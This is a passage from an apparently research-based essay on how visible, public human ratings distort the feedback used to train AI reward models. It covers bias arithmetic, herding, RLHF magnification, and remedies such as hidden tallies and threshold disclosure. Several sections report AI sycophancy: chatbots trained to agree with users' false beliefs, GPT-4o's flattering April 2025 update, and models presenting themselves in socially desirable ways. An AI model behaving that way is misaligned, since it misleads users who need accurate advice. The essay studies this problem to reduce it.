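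The reward model would learn a gap of −0.2, which best fits a 45% share. Developers can't correct this by adding 0.6 back to every blunt answer's score, because some raters care about their image much more than others.

### When raters are kind to both answers

Suppose the team channel makes the staff judge everything the company's chatbot writes more kindly. Both answers then get the same bonus, so $s_A - s_B$ is zero and the blunt answer's share stays at 60%, however much the staff care.

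A thumbs rating covers only one answer, so there is no second answer to cancel the kindness bonus. If half the staff would give an answer a thumbs-up in private, and kindness adds 1 to the number inside the sigmoid, 73% will give it one in public. A better answer that gets a thumbs-up from 62% of staff in private chats would then look worse. Star ratings also have a ceiling. If kindness adds a star, answers that deserve four and five stars both get five, and a developer who builds comparisons from the stars will record a tie.

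An experiment on AI models shows how much the choice of pairs matters. Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, had nine models play 50 invented characters and fill in a questionnaire on five personality traits. Each model answered once honestly and once to make the best possible impression. When the models rated one statement at a time, all nine shifted significantly towards the desirable end of every trait, for a total of 45 significant shifts. When they compared two equally desirable statements, only 4 of the 45 shifts were significant.

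The researchers had matched the statements in each of those pairs to within 0.18 points on a nine-point scale of desirability. Preference data usually lack this safeguard. A blunt answer and a flattering one differ in the quality the audience cares about, so comparing them doesn't cancel the bonus.

### When raters favour one kind of answer

More ratings can't correct a bias that always favors the same kind of answer. If 45% of the staff choose the blunt answer in public, a vote among 11 of them will put the flattering one first 63% of the time. With 101 voters this rises to 84%, and with 1,001 to 99.9%, so the developer becomes more certain of the wrong order.

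Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk quantify this for their hypothesis about raters under stress. If a fraction $f$ of the ratings shifts by $\delta$, the overall share shifts by $f\delta$, however many ratings there are. In one of their examples, a 15-point shift in 20% of the ratings moves the overall share by three points. The numbers are only illustrative, since the paper has no data.

By the same arithmetic, the damage is smaller when only some raters have an audience. If a fifth of the furniture company's ratings came from the team channel and the rest from private chats, the blunt answer would still win 57% of the ratings. The other answer would win only if more than about two thirds of the ratings were public.

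Random mistakes pull the blunt answer's share towards 50%, but unlike the distortion, they can't reverse the order unless more than half the clicks are wrong. If a fifth of the staff clicked the wrong button, the share would fall from 60% to 56%.

An audience reverses close comparisons most easily. If the true gap were 2 instead of 0.4, the same audience term would lower the blunt answer's share from 88% to 80%, still a clear majority. Errors in close comparisons can also be especially damaging. Wu deliberately swapped 30% of the labels in a public dataset. When the swaps affected the closest pairs, the smaller of two reward models changed its preference in 40% of cases, compared with 23% when they affected the clearest pairs. The swaps had nothing to do with an audience, but the results suggest that the error rate alone is a poor measure of the damage.

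### What the reward model learns

A reward model also has to score answers that no person has rated, so it learns features that the winning answers have in common. If the staff keep choosing praise in the team channel, the model may learn to score praise highly in general, even for somebody typing alone at home with no audience to please.

Reward models pick up on superficial features. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) tested this by rewriting answers to exaggerate one feature while trying to keep the rest the same. Reward models and AI judges chose the more structured version 89.5% of the time and the wordier one 60.1%. The paper links such biases to patterns in the training data. It didn't examine who was watching the raters, so it is an inference that reward models would also learn to favor publicly approved praise.

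Testing a reward model on comparisons from the same source as its training data, as with Stanford's Reddit pairs, could even make the problem worse. A model that ranked the flattering answer first would agree with 55% of the comparisons from the team channel. A model that had learned what the staff really thought would agree with only 45%, so the developer would probably discard it.

This test is not very sensitive even to random errors. When Wu swapped 10% of the labels at random, accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points. The average gap between the scores of chosen and rejected answers was more sensitive. For the smaller reward model, it halved when about 16% of the labels were wrong, and for the larger one, when about 33% were.

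### When raters copy one another

Herding reduces the amount of information in the ratings even if it doesn't favour any particular kind of answer. Suppose $n$ people each vote for or against an answer, a share $p$ would vote for it on average, and $\rho$ is the correlation between any two votes. To get the variance of the result, one adds up $n$ variances and $n(n-1)$ covariances, as *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) shows:

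$$\text{variance} = \frac{p(1-p)}{n}\,\big(1 + (n-1)\rho\big)$$

For independent votes, $\rho$ is zero and only the first part remains. The number of independent votes that would give the same variance, called the effective sample size, is therefore

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}.$$

With 100 votes and a correlation of 0.1, the effective sample size is 100 / 10.9, or about 9. If 60 of the 100 people chose the blunt answer, a developer who treated the votes as independent would calculate a 95% interval of about 50% to 70%. The correct interval would be roughly 28% to 92%, which is too wide to show which answer most people prefer.

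Adding voters hardly helps, because the effective sample size can never exceed $1/\rho$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between votes. At a correlation of 0.1, a million votes give less information than ten independent ones. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) reports an extreme case in which an AI model rated the same items repeatedly. Increasing the number of ratings from 10 to 20 raised the effective number only from 1.116 to 1.123.

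Unanimous agreement among judges doesn't prove much either. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten AI judges shared so many errors that even their unanimous verdicts provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges would.

Raters' judgments can be correlated even if they don't copy each other, for example because they work for the same manager. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk calculate that 1,000 raters in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 inside each group, would provide as much information as about 48 independent raters. They point out that nobody has directly measured this correlation among people who rate AI outputs, so 0.1 is only an illustration.

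A reward model learns from many comparisons, which reduces the effect of herding. Suppose a developer wants to know whether readers like answers with examples and has 1,000 forum votes. Those votes are worth about 92 independent votes if they come from ten discussions with 100 votes each, but about 909 if they come from 500 discussions with two votes each. The effects of lucky early votes should partly cancel out across discussions. They won't if early voters tend to share a taste, say for quick jokes, because herding then pushes later votes toward that taste.

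Correlation between raters and shared bias are separate problems. A thousand raters can all lean towards flattery because a manager is watching each of them, even if they never see one another's votes. Raters who copy one another can still be right on average.

### How training magnifies a small gap

In theory, the best trade-off between high scores and the penalty for drifting from the starting model gives each answer $y$ a probability

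$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\text{start}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\lambda},$$

where $\pi_{\text{start}}$ is the starting model's probability, $r$ is the reward model's score and $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty. The probabilities of all the answers have to add up to 1.

Suppose the chatbot can give only the blunt answer or the flattering one, and both are equally likely at the start. With $\lambda = 1$, it would give each answer as often as the raters had chosen it. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the formula multiplies every gap in the scores by ten. The table shows the result for different mixtures of private and public ratings, with the same true gap of 0.4 and audience term of −0.6.

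| Ratings from the team channel | Raters who choose the blunt answer | Gap the reward model learns | How often the trained chatbot is blunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 0.40 | 98% |
| One in five | 57% | 0.28 | 94% |
| Half | 52% | 0.10 | 73% |
| All | 45% | −0.20 | 12% |

The ratings differ by only 15 percentage points between the first and last rows, but the chatbot's behaviour differs by 86. In this example, a small minority of public ratings does little harm. A weaker audience effect also does less harm. If every rating were public but the audience term were −0.2, the chatbot would be blunt 88% of the time.

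A smaller distortion is enough to change the chatbot's behavior when preferences are nearly tied. If the staff were privately split 50–50 and an audience lowered the blunt answer's share to 45%, the chatbot would again be blunt only 12% of the time.

The result also depends on the starting model. If it flattered people in only 1% of its answers, the distorted scores in the last row would raise this to about 7%, not 88%. Real chatbots also choose among a vast number of answers, and their training stops well short of the theoretical optimum. The table therefore shows how magnification works but doesn't predict how any product will behave.

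A developer might not notice the damage. Wu used damaged reward models to pick the highest-scoring of up to 64 answers. A model trained with half its labels swapped picked answers that were no better than random ones, as judged by a reward model trained on the original labels. But the scores it gave its picks still rose when it had more answers to choose from, which would have looked like progress.

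### Evidence from sycophancy

Researchers have studied this magnification most closely for sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to tell users what they want to hear. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) define it narrowly as agreement with a user's false belief. They prove that light training makes a chatbot more sycophantic if the starting model's answers that agree with the false belief score higher on average than those that correct it. Under heavier training, the highest-scoring answers matter most, so a few exceptionally well-rated sycophantic answers can be enough to increase sycophancy.

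They also trace the difference in scores back to the raters. The difference depends on the average strength of the raters' preference, measured as log-odds (the logarithm of the share for divided by the share against), not on how many comparisons the agreeing answer wins. Suppose 60% of raters prefer the agreeing answer in nine comparisons, and 1% do in a tenth. The nine narrow wins add about 3.6 to the total log-odds, and the one large loss subtracts about 4.6. The reward model would then favour correction on average, even though the agreeing answer won nine of the ten comparisons. By the same reasoning, many mild audience effects could matter less than a few private judgements that everyone shares.

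Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favour answers that agree with a user's mistake. They took factual questions, added a wrong suggestion from the user, and generated 64 answers to each that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it. Publicly available reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of the questions.

On those questions, picking the best-scoring of several answers made the chatbot more sycophantic, and the effect grew with the number of answers to pick from. On the other questions, the same procedure made it less sycophantic. These results are good evidence for the magnifying step but weaker evidence about the raters, because a reward model can also favour a wrong answer when it fails to detect the mistake.

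Raters can be biased even when their ratings are private. Shapira and colleagues suggest that people may favour an answer because it matches their own beliefs, and they expect this bias to be strongest when the person who wrote the question also rates the answers.

They also propose subtracting just enough from the scores of agreeing answers to keep training from making the chatbot more sycophantic. In the furniture example, a similar correction would subtract 0.2 from the flattering answer's score, and the chatbot would be blunt half the time, as it was before training. Making it blunt 98% of the time would require a correction of 0.6, the full audience term, which the developer doesn't know.

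A chatbot may learn to agree even from ratings that contain no mistakes. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that when users made correct factual claims, raters favoured the more agreeable answer by about 14 percentage points in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena. They point out that a model trained on many such cases could learn that agreement is rewarded in general.

Some causes of sycophancy do not involve human ratings. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues had an AI judge reward qualities such as supportiveness and empathy, a small model trained on its scores agreed inappropriately about three percentage points more often than one trained with those qualities de-emphasized. Across 14 already trained models, putting a profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about seven points.

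### Language models that try to look good

Many language models describe themselves flatteringly when they answer questionnaires. In *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024) gave several models a 100-question personality test and varied the number of questions per prompt. GPT-4's answers scored as more outgoing, conscientious and agreeable, and less anxious, when the prompt contained 20 questions than when it contained one. The average shift was 1.2 times the standard deviation among people. Telling GPT-4 that it was taking a personality test had a similar effect even when the prompt contained only one question.

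O'Malley (2026), in *Social Desirability Bias in Health Screening Questionnaire Responses Generated by OpenAI Models*, found the same pattern in health questionnaires. Four OpenAI models each played a random member of the public and completed four questionnaires, either one question at a time or all at once. In 14 of the 16 combinations of model and questionnaire, the models seemed significantly healthier when they saw the whole questionnaire. GPT-4o mini's average depression score, for example, fell from 17.5 to 5.6 out of 27. But the same model reported drinking more, and O'Malley warns that a longer prompt could change the answers for reasons other than social desirability bias.

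Models also give more socially desirable answers than people do. In *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling*, Chapala, Mironov and Deng (2025) had three models answer questions from an American election survey while playing people with various backgrounds. The models chose the socially desirable options more often than real respondents did. Asking what "this respondent" would think, instead of asking directly, reduced this bias in some cases.

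### Why visible feedback may not be the cause

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *PACIFIC*, asked a small model to infer people's personalities from their stated preferences. It recognised high levels of traits such as openness but mostly missed low ones. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to a social desirability bias caused by RLHF, but they didn't test this by comparing the model with a version that hadn't been through RLHF.

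Weeber, Hinz and colleagues (2026) came closer to such a test in *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* by comparing five models before and after instruction tuning, the training that turns a model that only continues text into one that follows instructions. In one task, the models played a landlord and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to invite various applicants to view a home. People who did the same task rated trans women 0.21 points lower than men. The largest Llama model rated trans women 0.18 points lower than men before tuning and 0.05 points higher afterwards.

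This fits the idea that later training teaches models to give approved answers, and Weeber and colleagues found that such answers were generally stronger in tuned models. But the Mistral model already rated trans women 0.17 points higher than men before tuning, and 0.15 points higher afterwards. The researchers say they haven't proved their explanation, since they didn't train the models or know the details of how others had. Instruction tuning usually includes both example answers and preference data, so the comparison can't show which made the difference.

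Even if preference data were shown to be responsible, that wouldn't prove that an audience had influenced the raters. Raters may privately like modest, considerate answers, or they may have been instructed to choose them. Chapala and colleagues suspect that developers' deliberate efforts to suppress stereotypes explain much of the bias they found. In any of these cases, the reward model could learn to favour approved answers even if $w = 0$ for every rater.

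An audience could also have influenced the models before anyone rated their answers. Language models learn from text that people wrote for others to read, and people who describe themselves in public tend to leave out their worst habits. A model could learn from this text to leave out its own worst habits when it describes itself.

The size of the bias isn't evidence that preference training causes it either. When Salecha and colleagues compared asking one question with asking ten, Llama 2 shifted by 0.18 human standard deviations and Llama 3 by 0.98, although Meta had trained both on human preferences. A chatbot trained only on anonymous ratings might describe itself just as favorably. To identify the effect of visibility, researchers would have to collect public and private ratings of the same answers from randomly chosen groups and train a separate model on each set of ratings.

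## Is the private answer the right one to train on?

The private answer is usually the right one to train on if the developer wants to know which answer the rater herself prefers. But people can privately reward an answer because it flatters them, as ChatGPT's users apparently did in April 2025. Having to justify a choice can make people think harder, but mainly when they don't know what their audience wants to hear, and people in an office chat channel usually know that.

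### The case for private answers

Private answers are better evidence of what people think. In Braghieri's study of Californian students, public answers carried at least a quarter less information than private ones. A private rater also has no reason to please or fear anyone except whoever collects the data.

A rating that someone gives alone is also closer to the way most people use a chatbot than one she gives in front of a team. If the furniture company's employee asks at her desk whether the second shop will fail, she needs an accurate forecast rather than one her colleagues would applaud.

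The case for training on private answers assumes that the aim is to learn what raters already prefer. Those who argue for public answers often doubt that people's unexamined preferences are worth learning.

### When having to justify an answer helps

Psychologists use the term "accountability" for the expectation of having to justify one's views. In *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989) asked 325 people about affirmative action, capital punishment, a freeze on nuclear weapons and university tuition fees. They told some participants that their answers were anonymous. Others expected to defend their answers to another participant, who was liberal, conservative or of unknown views. Some participants wrote down their thoughts before marking their opinions on a scale, and others marked their opinions first.

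The researchers scored the written thoughts for complexity on a scale from 1 to 7. Someone who called capital punishment barbaric and wrote nothing more scored 1. Someone who felt that some crimes deserved death, but worried about executing an innocent person, scored 3.

| Expected audience | Complexity, thoughts first | Complexity, opinion first | Opinion, thoughts first (7 = most liberal) |
|---|---|---|---|
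| None | 1.56 | 1.64 | 4.80 |
| Views unknown | 2.05 | 1.39 | 4.68 |
| Liberal | 1.66 | 1.32 | 5.49 |
| Conservative | 1.76 | 1.47 | 4.37 |

Participants who had to think before giving an opinion, and didn't know their audience's views, considered more sides of the question. Those who knew the audience's views moved their opinions towards them. Participants who had already given an opinion seem to have spent their effort defending it, since they thought about the question in simpler terms than people with no audience did.

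The improvement was modest, and even in the best condition the average was only about halfway between the one-sided example and the two-sided one. More complex thinking isn't always more accurate, and these questions had no correct answers. But Tetlock and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which accountable people were less overconfident and more willing to revise a first impression.

The shift towards a known audience's views may not have been pure pretence. It appeared only among people who had written down their thoughts first, so Tetlock and colleagues suggest that participants had tried to see the issue from the other person's point of view. Some of them may have come to partly believe what they said.

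Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, reviewed research on when accountability reduces bias, has no effect or makes bias worse. Tetlock later told Government Executive (2017) that most forms of accountability don't improve judgement. Accountability helps only when people respect their audience, don't know its views and don't feel pressed to justify what they have already said or done. The furniture company's team channel doesn't meet these conditions, because the employee knows who wrote the plan and what that person would like to hear.

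Results from working professionals are less encouraging. In *Do the Right Thing*, staff from several advertising agencies took part in a simulated meeting about an advertisement. Accountability could lead them to emphasise information that was acceptable to the people they answered to, rather than the most accurate information.

What people are held accountable for also matters. Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and von Helversen write that judging people by their results has mostly had bad side effects, while judging them by how they reached a decision has helped in a range of tasks. They add that this benefit may be limited to tasks that require weighing all the available information. Comparing two long business assessments is such a task, but picking the prettier of two images probably isn't. Consensus scoring judges raters by a result, so this research gives little reason to expect it to make them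 more careful.

### Should raters, like voters, answer in the open?

Political philosophers have had a similar argument about the secret ballot. John Stuart Mill argued in 1861 that a vote is a power over other people, held in trust for the public. *Secret Ballots* (2006), a blog discussion, quotes a passage in which Mill says a voter has to use his best judgement as if he "were the sole voter". Mill thought the public should be able to see and criticise how each person voted, since everyone has to live with the result.

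This applies to some raters more than others. A paid rater helps shape a chatbot that millions of strangers will use, so she too has a little power over other people, unlike someone rating film suggestions for her own account.

Mill accepted that voters had needed secrecy when landlords and employers could punish them, but he believed this danger had faded. It hasn't faded for a rater whose client can withhold her pay. Lever (2012) also rejects Mill's case against the secret ballot, and argues that privacy is part of democracy as well as useful to it. That argument applies less to raters, because rating a chatbot isn't a democratic right and a company may reasonably ask its raters for their reasons. The danger of pressure remains a good reply to Mill for both voting and rating.

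In *Unveiling the Vote* (1990), Brennan and Pettit made a different argument for openness. They say the case for secrecy assumes that people reliably vote for the outcomes they want. But one vote almost never decides an election, so a voter can indulge a whim or a grudge with little chance of changing the result. If others could see her vote, she would have a reason to cast one she could defend in discussion. They admit that bribery and intimidation are dangers, but think many modern societies could prevent them without secrecy.

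Their point about low stakes also applies to ratings. A single rating among hundreds of thousands hardly changes a reward model, so a rater loses nothing by choosing the longer answer without reading either one. Requiring her to explain her choice might prevent this.

If votes were public, strangers would have little reason to look up one person's vote among millions, but the voter's boss, neighbours and family might. The voter already knows what many of them think, so open voting would often produce the kind of accountability that made people conform in the 1989 experiment. An answer that is easy to defend also isn't always the better one. Most people, for example, would struggle to justify why one joke is funnier than another.

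### Filtering out bad preferences

A sincere preference can also be nasty. *Laundering preferences* (Goodin, 2010; first published in 1986) begins with a problem for utilitarianism, the view that what matters is how much utility people get. If nothing else counts, a sadist's pleasure has the same standing as a starving person's relief at being fed. Goodin holds that some preferences are too perverse to deserve respect. Laundering preferences means removing these before adding up the rest.

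Suppose an employee asks the chatbot for a message that will humiliate a colleague, and privately gives the cruellest draft a thumbs-up. Her rating is good evidence of what she wanted, but a developer shouldn't train on it. If her team had been watching, she would probably have chosen a milder draft, which would have kept some of the cruelty out of the training data.

But an audience filters out whatever it dislikes, not only what is vicious. Colleagues who would discourage a cruel message might also discourage the blunt assessment of their shop. A developer can instead exclude harassment with a written rule, without showing any rater's answers to her colleagues.

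It is hard to write rules for which preferences to exclude. A rule that ignored every preference about how other people fare would exclude kindness along with sadism. Chang (2000), in *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare*, treats altruistic and antisocial preferences together as one part of the laundering problem.

People may also launder their own preferences by choosing in public what they think they ought to want. The people who rejected unfair offers more often when they thought they were training an AI may have been applying a standard they believe in, or they may have wanted to look fair. One way to tell would be to ask them later, in private, whether they still stood by those choices.

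### What a visible choice hides

In *Image versus Information*, Ali and Bénabou (2020) analysed a trade-off that even a well-meaning person in charge faces. Visibility encourages people to behave better, but it makes their behaviour a worse guide to what they value.

Imagine a council that wants to know how much residents value a park. It watches how many hours they spend looking after it, and then decides how much public money to add. A simplified version of the model is

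$$\bar{a} = \theta + \beta\mu.$$

Here $\bar{a}$ is the average number of hours, $\theta$ is how much residents value the park, and $\mu$ is how much they care, on average, about looking good. The council controls $\beta$, which is how strongly visibility pushes residents to volunteer, and can raise it by posting the volunteers' names on a board.

If the council knew $\mu$, it could subtract $\beta\mu$ and recover $\theta$ exactly. In practice it has only a rough idea of $\mu$. The more visible the volunteers are, the more that uncertainty matters. If the council has no other evidence, the weight it should put on the volunteers' hours, as opposed to its earlier beliefs, is

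$$\gamma = \frac{\sigma_\theta^2}{\sigma_\theta^2 + \beta^2\sigma_\mu^2},$$

where $\sigma_\theta$ and $\sigma_\mu$ measure its uncertainty about $\theta$ and $\mu$. Suppose both are 1 and the council expects $\mu$ to be 2. With no visibility, it gets no extra hours but can rely completely on what it sees. At $\beta = 1$ it expects two extra hours per person, and the weight falls to 0.5. At $\beta = 2$ it expects four extra hours and the weight is only 0.2.

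The best policy in the model is some visibility, but less than the council would choose if it could find out $\mu$ afterwards. The council should allow more privacy when it has little other information about what residents want, and usually also when their values are hard to predict. Ali and Bénabou warn that where people fear stigma, laws based on observed behaviour will lag far behind what society values. A chatbot trained on public ratings might similarly keep giving approved answers that most people no longer privately believe.

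An AI developer mainly collects ratings to learn $\theta$, what people value, so the trade-off should favour privacy more than it does for the council. The developer might still want visibility to make raters careful, but it could pay for care instead. Ali and Bénabou add payments to the model and find that, if raising the money has no hidden costs, the best policy relies on payment and uses no publicity. Payment is harder to use for ratings than for a park, because a council can count hours but a developer can't see how carefully a rater read two answers.

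The model leaves out the possible benefit in the accountability experiments. In the model, visibility changes how much people contribute, but it doesn't make them think better about what the park is worth.

### When private feedback misleads

ChatGPT's users rated its answers in their own chats, yet their feedback still seems to have pushed GPT-4o towards flattery. OpenAI's early assessment was that the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and the other changes in its April 2025 update together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers, which the company thinks probably amplified the problem. Because OpenAI changed several things at once, its account doesn't show how much the ratings contributed on their own.

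Some expert testers had warned OpenAI that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the company's automated tests looked good and the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. OpenAI followed the users' feedback and later called that the wrong decision. The users were reporting whether they liked the model, while the testers' job was to judge whether it behaved well.

In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, thought that using thumbs-up data at all was risky. That may go too far, since OpenAI notes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. More privacy wouldn't have helped, because someone who enjoys hearing that her idea is brilliant can give a sincere thumbs-up.

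In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) found a similar gap between what people respond to and what they say they want. In February 2023 they recruited 806 Twitter users. For each person, they collected the first ten tweets Twitter's algorithm would have shown and the ten latest tweets from accounts the person followed. The algorithm chose tweets by predicting engagement, such as replying, retweeting or lingering for two minutes.

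When users were asked whether they wanted to see tweets like the ones shown, they rated those the algorithm selected only 0.06 standard deviations higher overall than those in the chronological feed. They rated the political tweets it selected 0.18 standard deviations lower than the chronological feed's political tweets. The algorithm's political tweets were also much angrier. Yet in Twitter's own experiments, people had spent more time on the site with the algorithm than without it.

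The study didn't compare public with private feedback, since engagement includes both public acts, such as retweeting, and private ones, such as lingering on a tweet. Users also gave their survey answers to researchers, whom they may have wanted to impress. The answers showed some bias too. When Milli and colleagues picked the ten tweets each user said they most wanted, the selection was less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's, mostly because it left out tweets from the other political side and attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common. The researchers had only about 20 tweets per user to choose from, so a larger pool might have given a better result.

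A newer study, *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026), makes it harder to argue that privacy brings out people's values. It surveyed American X users about their values in September and October 2024 and used a language model to identify the values expressed in posts. The table shows how well the posts that users responded to matched the users' stated values, on a scale from −1 to 1.

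| Action | Who could see it | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | The post's author | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Repost | Other users | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Reply | Other users | −0.07 | 0.06 |

X had hidden likes from everyone but the post's author about three months earlier, yet reposts, which are public, matched people's values best. Privacy alone therefore doesn't seem to be enough to bring them out. Replies are as public as reposts but matched worst, perhaps because people reply to posts that annoy them. The motive for each action seems to matter more than who can see it.

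These figures come from only 961 actions by 149 people. Participants may also have described their values flatteringly. Since reposts are also a form of public self-presentation, this would make them seem to match participants' values more closely than they do.

Keeping answers private doesn't work, either, if people don't believe they're private. In a national survey reported in *Is There a Secret Ballot?* (2012), 25% of respondents didn't believe their votes were secret, and social pressures appeared to have more effect on how these respondents voted. More than 70% of respondents said they told others how they had voted. A rater who expects to tell her colleagues what she chose may choose with them in mind, even if the software hides her choice from them.

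### Enjoying, judging and defending an answer

Developers need to decide what they want to know before they can say which answer is right. The furniture company's employee might enjoy the flattering assessment and still judge the blunt one more useful. She might defend the flattering one to the colleagues who wrote the plan, and the blunt one to a bank about to lend the money.

| What the developer wants to know | A suitable question | Conditions | Main risk |
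|---|---|---|---|
| What she enjoys | Which did you like more? | Private, straight after reading | Rewarding flattery |
| What she judges good | Which would serve the user better? | Private, with time to think | Guessing what the collector wants |
| What she would defend | Which could you justify to someone whose views you don't know? | She knows before choosing that she will have to explain | Favouring whatever is easiest to put into words |

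Enjoyment is a reasonable target for a chatbot that writes bedtime stories, but a poor one for medical or business advice, where a good answer may be unwelcome. The answer that people would defend to others matters most when a chatbot speaks for someone else, such as a tax office that has to treat everyone alike. Even then, raters should defend their choices to an audience whose views they can't guess.

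A developer could also ask the same person for both a public and a private answer. *Open-Secret Voting* discusses a political version, in which a group votes on the same question once openly and once in secret. Collecting both answers would show that the employee prefers the blunt assessment in private and the flattering one in the team channel. It wouldn't show which answer to train on, but a chatbot that assesses business plans should be trained on the private one.

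## How can feedback be collected so that visibility distorts it less?

The safest measures are simple: recording each person's answer before showing her anyone else's, keeping her name from people she might want to please, and not paying her for agreeing with the majority. More elaborate methods include randomised response, which uses something like a coin toss to hide each person's choice, and schemes known as truth serums, which pay people for honest answers even when nobody can check them. Both work in theory but have had mixed results with real people. A developer can measure how much visibility distorts its own data by running a randomised experiment with a few thousand labels.

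### Recording the answer first

People can't follow ratings they haven't seen. If the furniture company hid all reactions in the team channel until an employee had made her own choice, forty thumbs-up for the flattering assessment couldn't sway her. She could still look at the tally afterwards.

Visitors to *“Get Lit” with Matt Taibbi and Brad Pearce*, a page on the opinion site Society Speaks, have to vote on five statements before they can see how others voted. The site's operators say this prevents groupthink.

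If raters can change their minds after seeing the tally, a developer should keep both the original and the revised ratings. The original is better evidence of what a rater prefers. On a factual question, the revised one may be more accurate, as individuals' revised estimates probably were in the Zurich experiment. Teams that discuss responses before rating them can also record original ratings by having everyone write down a choice before the discussion starts. The main drawback is the time spent waiting for everyone to finish.

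Evidence from real sites is only suggestive. Glenski and Weninger describe Wu and Huberman's comparison of two platforms, one that showed earlier ratings and one that hid them until the user had voted. Opinions followed regular patterns on the platform that hid earlier ratings, but tended to end up either neutral or polarised on the one that showed them. Other differences between the platforms could explain this contrast.

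### What happened when Reddit forums hid scores

Since 2013, Reddit has let the moderators of each forum hide the scores of new comments for up to a day. In *How Collaborative Filtering Shapes Discussion on Reddit*, Tausczik and Cupani (2020) studied 226 forums about software and data science. Moderators hid scores in 34 of these forums, and in at least half of the 34 they did so for an hour or less. The researchers matched the 34 forums with 34 similar ones that showed scores.

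| Measure | Scores visible | Scores hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Posts that got a reply | 71% | 80% |
| Replies with links, per post | 0.92 | 1.07 |
| Blocks of code in replies, per post | 0.24 | 0.14 |
| Poor replies, per post | 0.10 | 0.16 |

Tausczik and Cupani suggest that hiding scores makes joining in less daunting but also removes a reward for effort, such as the extra work of writing code rather than pasting a link. If they are right, hiding scores changes which answers people write as well as how they rate them. But moderators chose whether to hide scores, so the forums may have differed in ways that the matching did not account for.

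The study didn't measure whether votes became more independent. The researchers expected hidden scores to draw attention away from early comments and encourage longer discussions, but found little sign of either. One possible reason is that users could still sort comments by score, which reveals their ranking. Glenski and Weninger describe an experiment by Lerman and Hogg in which showing posts in random order produced the least biased ratings, while sorting by popularity made the results inconsistent. However, random order could also show users many dull posts.

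Developers who build training pairs from Reddit can't simply pick out the votes cast while scores were hidden, because the data Reddit supplies don't include the time of each vote.

When a site hides scores, readers also lose a way to choose what to read. One commenter on *LessWrong Shows You Social Signals Before the Comment*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reads perhaps 10% of what they scroll past and uses scores to choose. Hiding scores may also have little benefit on some sites. The post describes a 2013 test in which the writer Gwern randomly upvoted or downvoted articles by eight LessWrong authors, adding a short comment each time. A month later the votes had made no statistically significant difference, although the test was too small to rule one out.

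Hiding other people's choices doesn't add reading in side-by-side comparisons, because the rater has to read both answers anyway. It is therefore an easy decision for paid comparisons and a harder one for forums.

### Separating names from answers

If raters worry that colleagues will see their choices, hiding the tally won't help, but the company can split its records. One team keeps the raters' names and handles their pay, while another trains the model on choices labeled with random codes. Managers see neither set of records. The ratings are private but not anonymous, because the company could still link the two sets.

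Raters also need to know about this arrangement for it to work. A truthful notice might read: "We store your choice under a code. Our payments team can link the code to your name. Your manager and colleagues can't." A promise of anonymity would be false here, and repeating the reassurance could make raters wary.

The evidence that promises of anonymity work is weaker than their popularity suggests. Bursztyn and colleagues report that people seem more willing to admit to drug use or tax evasion when researchers promise anonymity. But in a 2012 experiment by Barmettler and colleagues, hiding identities from the experimenters had no significant effect on how participants behaved in games about sharing money.

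Secrecy also can't help someone who is ashamed of her preference even in private. Bursztyn and colleagues suggest asking what other people would choose, or introducing the question in a way that makes either answer seem normal. The evidence is scarce for the first idea and mixed for the second. Answers about other people may also reflect mistaken beliefs about what they like.

### Letting raters choose when to be named

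Sometimes a team needs to know who supported what. Braghieri, Bursztyn and Fasnacht (2026), in *Threshold Disclosure in Collective Decisions*, tested a compromise in which each voter sets a condition for releasing her name. An employee who picks the blunt assessment could set her threshold at 50%, so that her colleagues would see her name beside her vote only if at least half of the voters had also picked that assessment.

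In late 2025 the researchers asked 298 students at the University of California, Berkeley, to vote on whether transgender women should be allowed to compete in women's college sports. They randomly assigned the students to a private vote, a public vote or a vote with thresholds. Most students considered a vote in favour more socially acceptable.

| Share of all participants | Private | Public | Threshold |
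|---|---|---|---|
| Abstained | 21.7% | 37.1% | 17.2% |
| Voted against, the less accepted option | 43.4% | 22.9% | 42.5% |
| Had their vote shown with their name | 0% | 62.9% | 33.3% |

Public voting reversed the result, with 45% of voters in favour in private and 64% in public. Students in the threshold group voted much like those in the private group, and a third of them still had their votes revealed. With only about 100 students in each group, the experiment can't rule out a ten-point difference between the threshold and private votes, but it does show that thresholds removed most of the distortion on this question.

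The rise in abstentions matters for optional feedback. If people treat a thumbs button the same way, they may withhold more of their critical ratings when others can see them, as well as give more insincere ratings.

Thresholds protect people less in small teams. Suppose five colleagues vote and the totals show three votes for the flattering assessment and two for the blunt one. If the three have agreed to be named, everybody knows who the other two are. In a larger group where some people abstain, a blank beside someone's name doesn't reveal her choice, because it could mean that she didn't vote.

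### Randomised response, step by step

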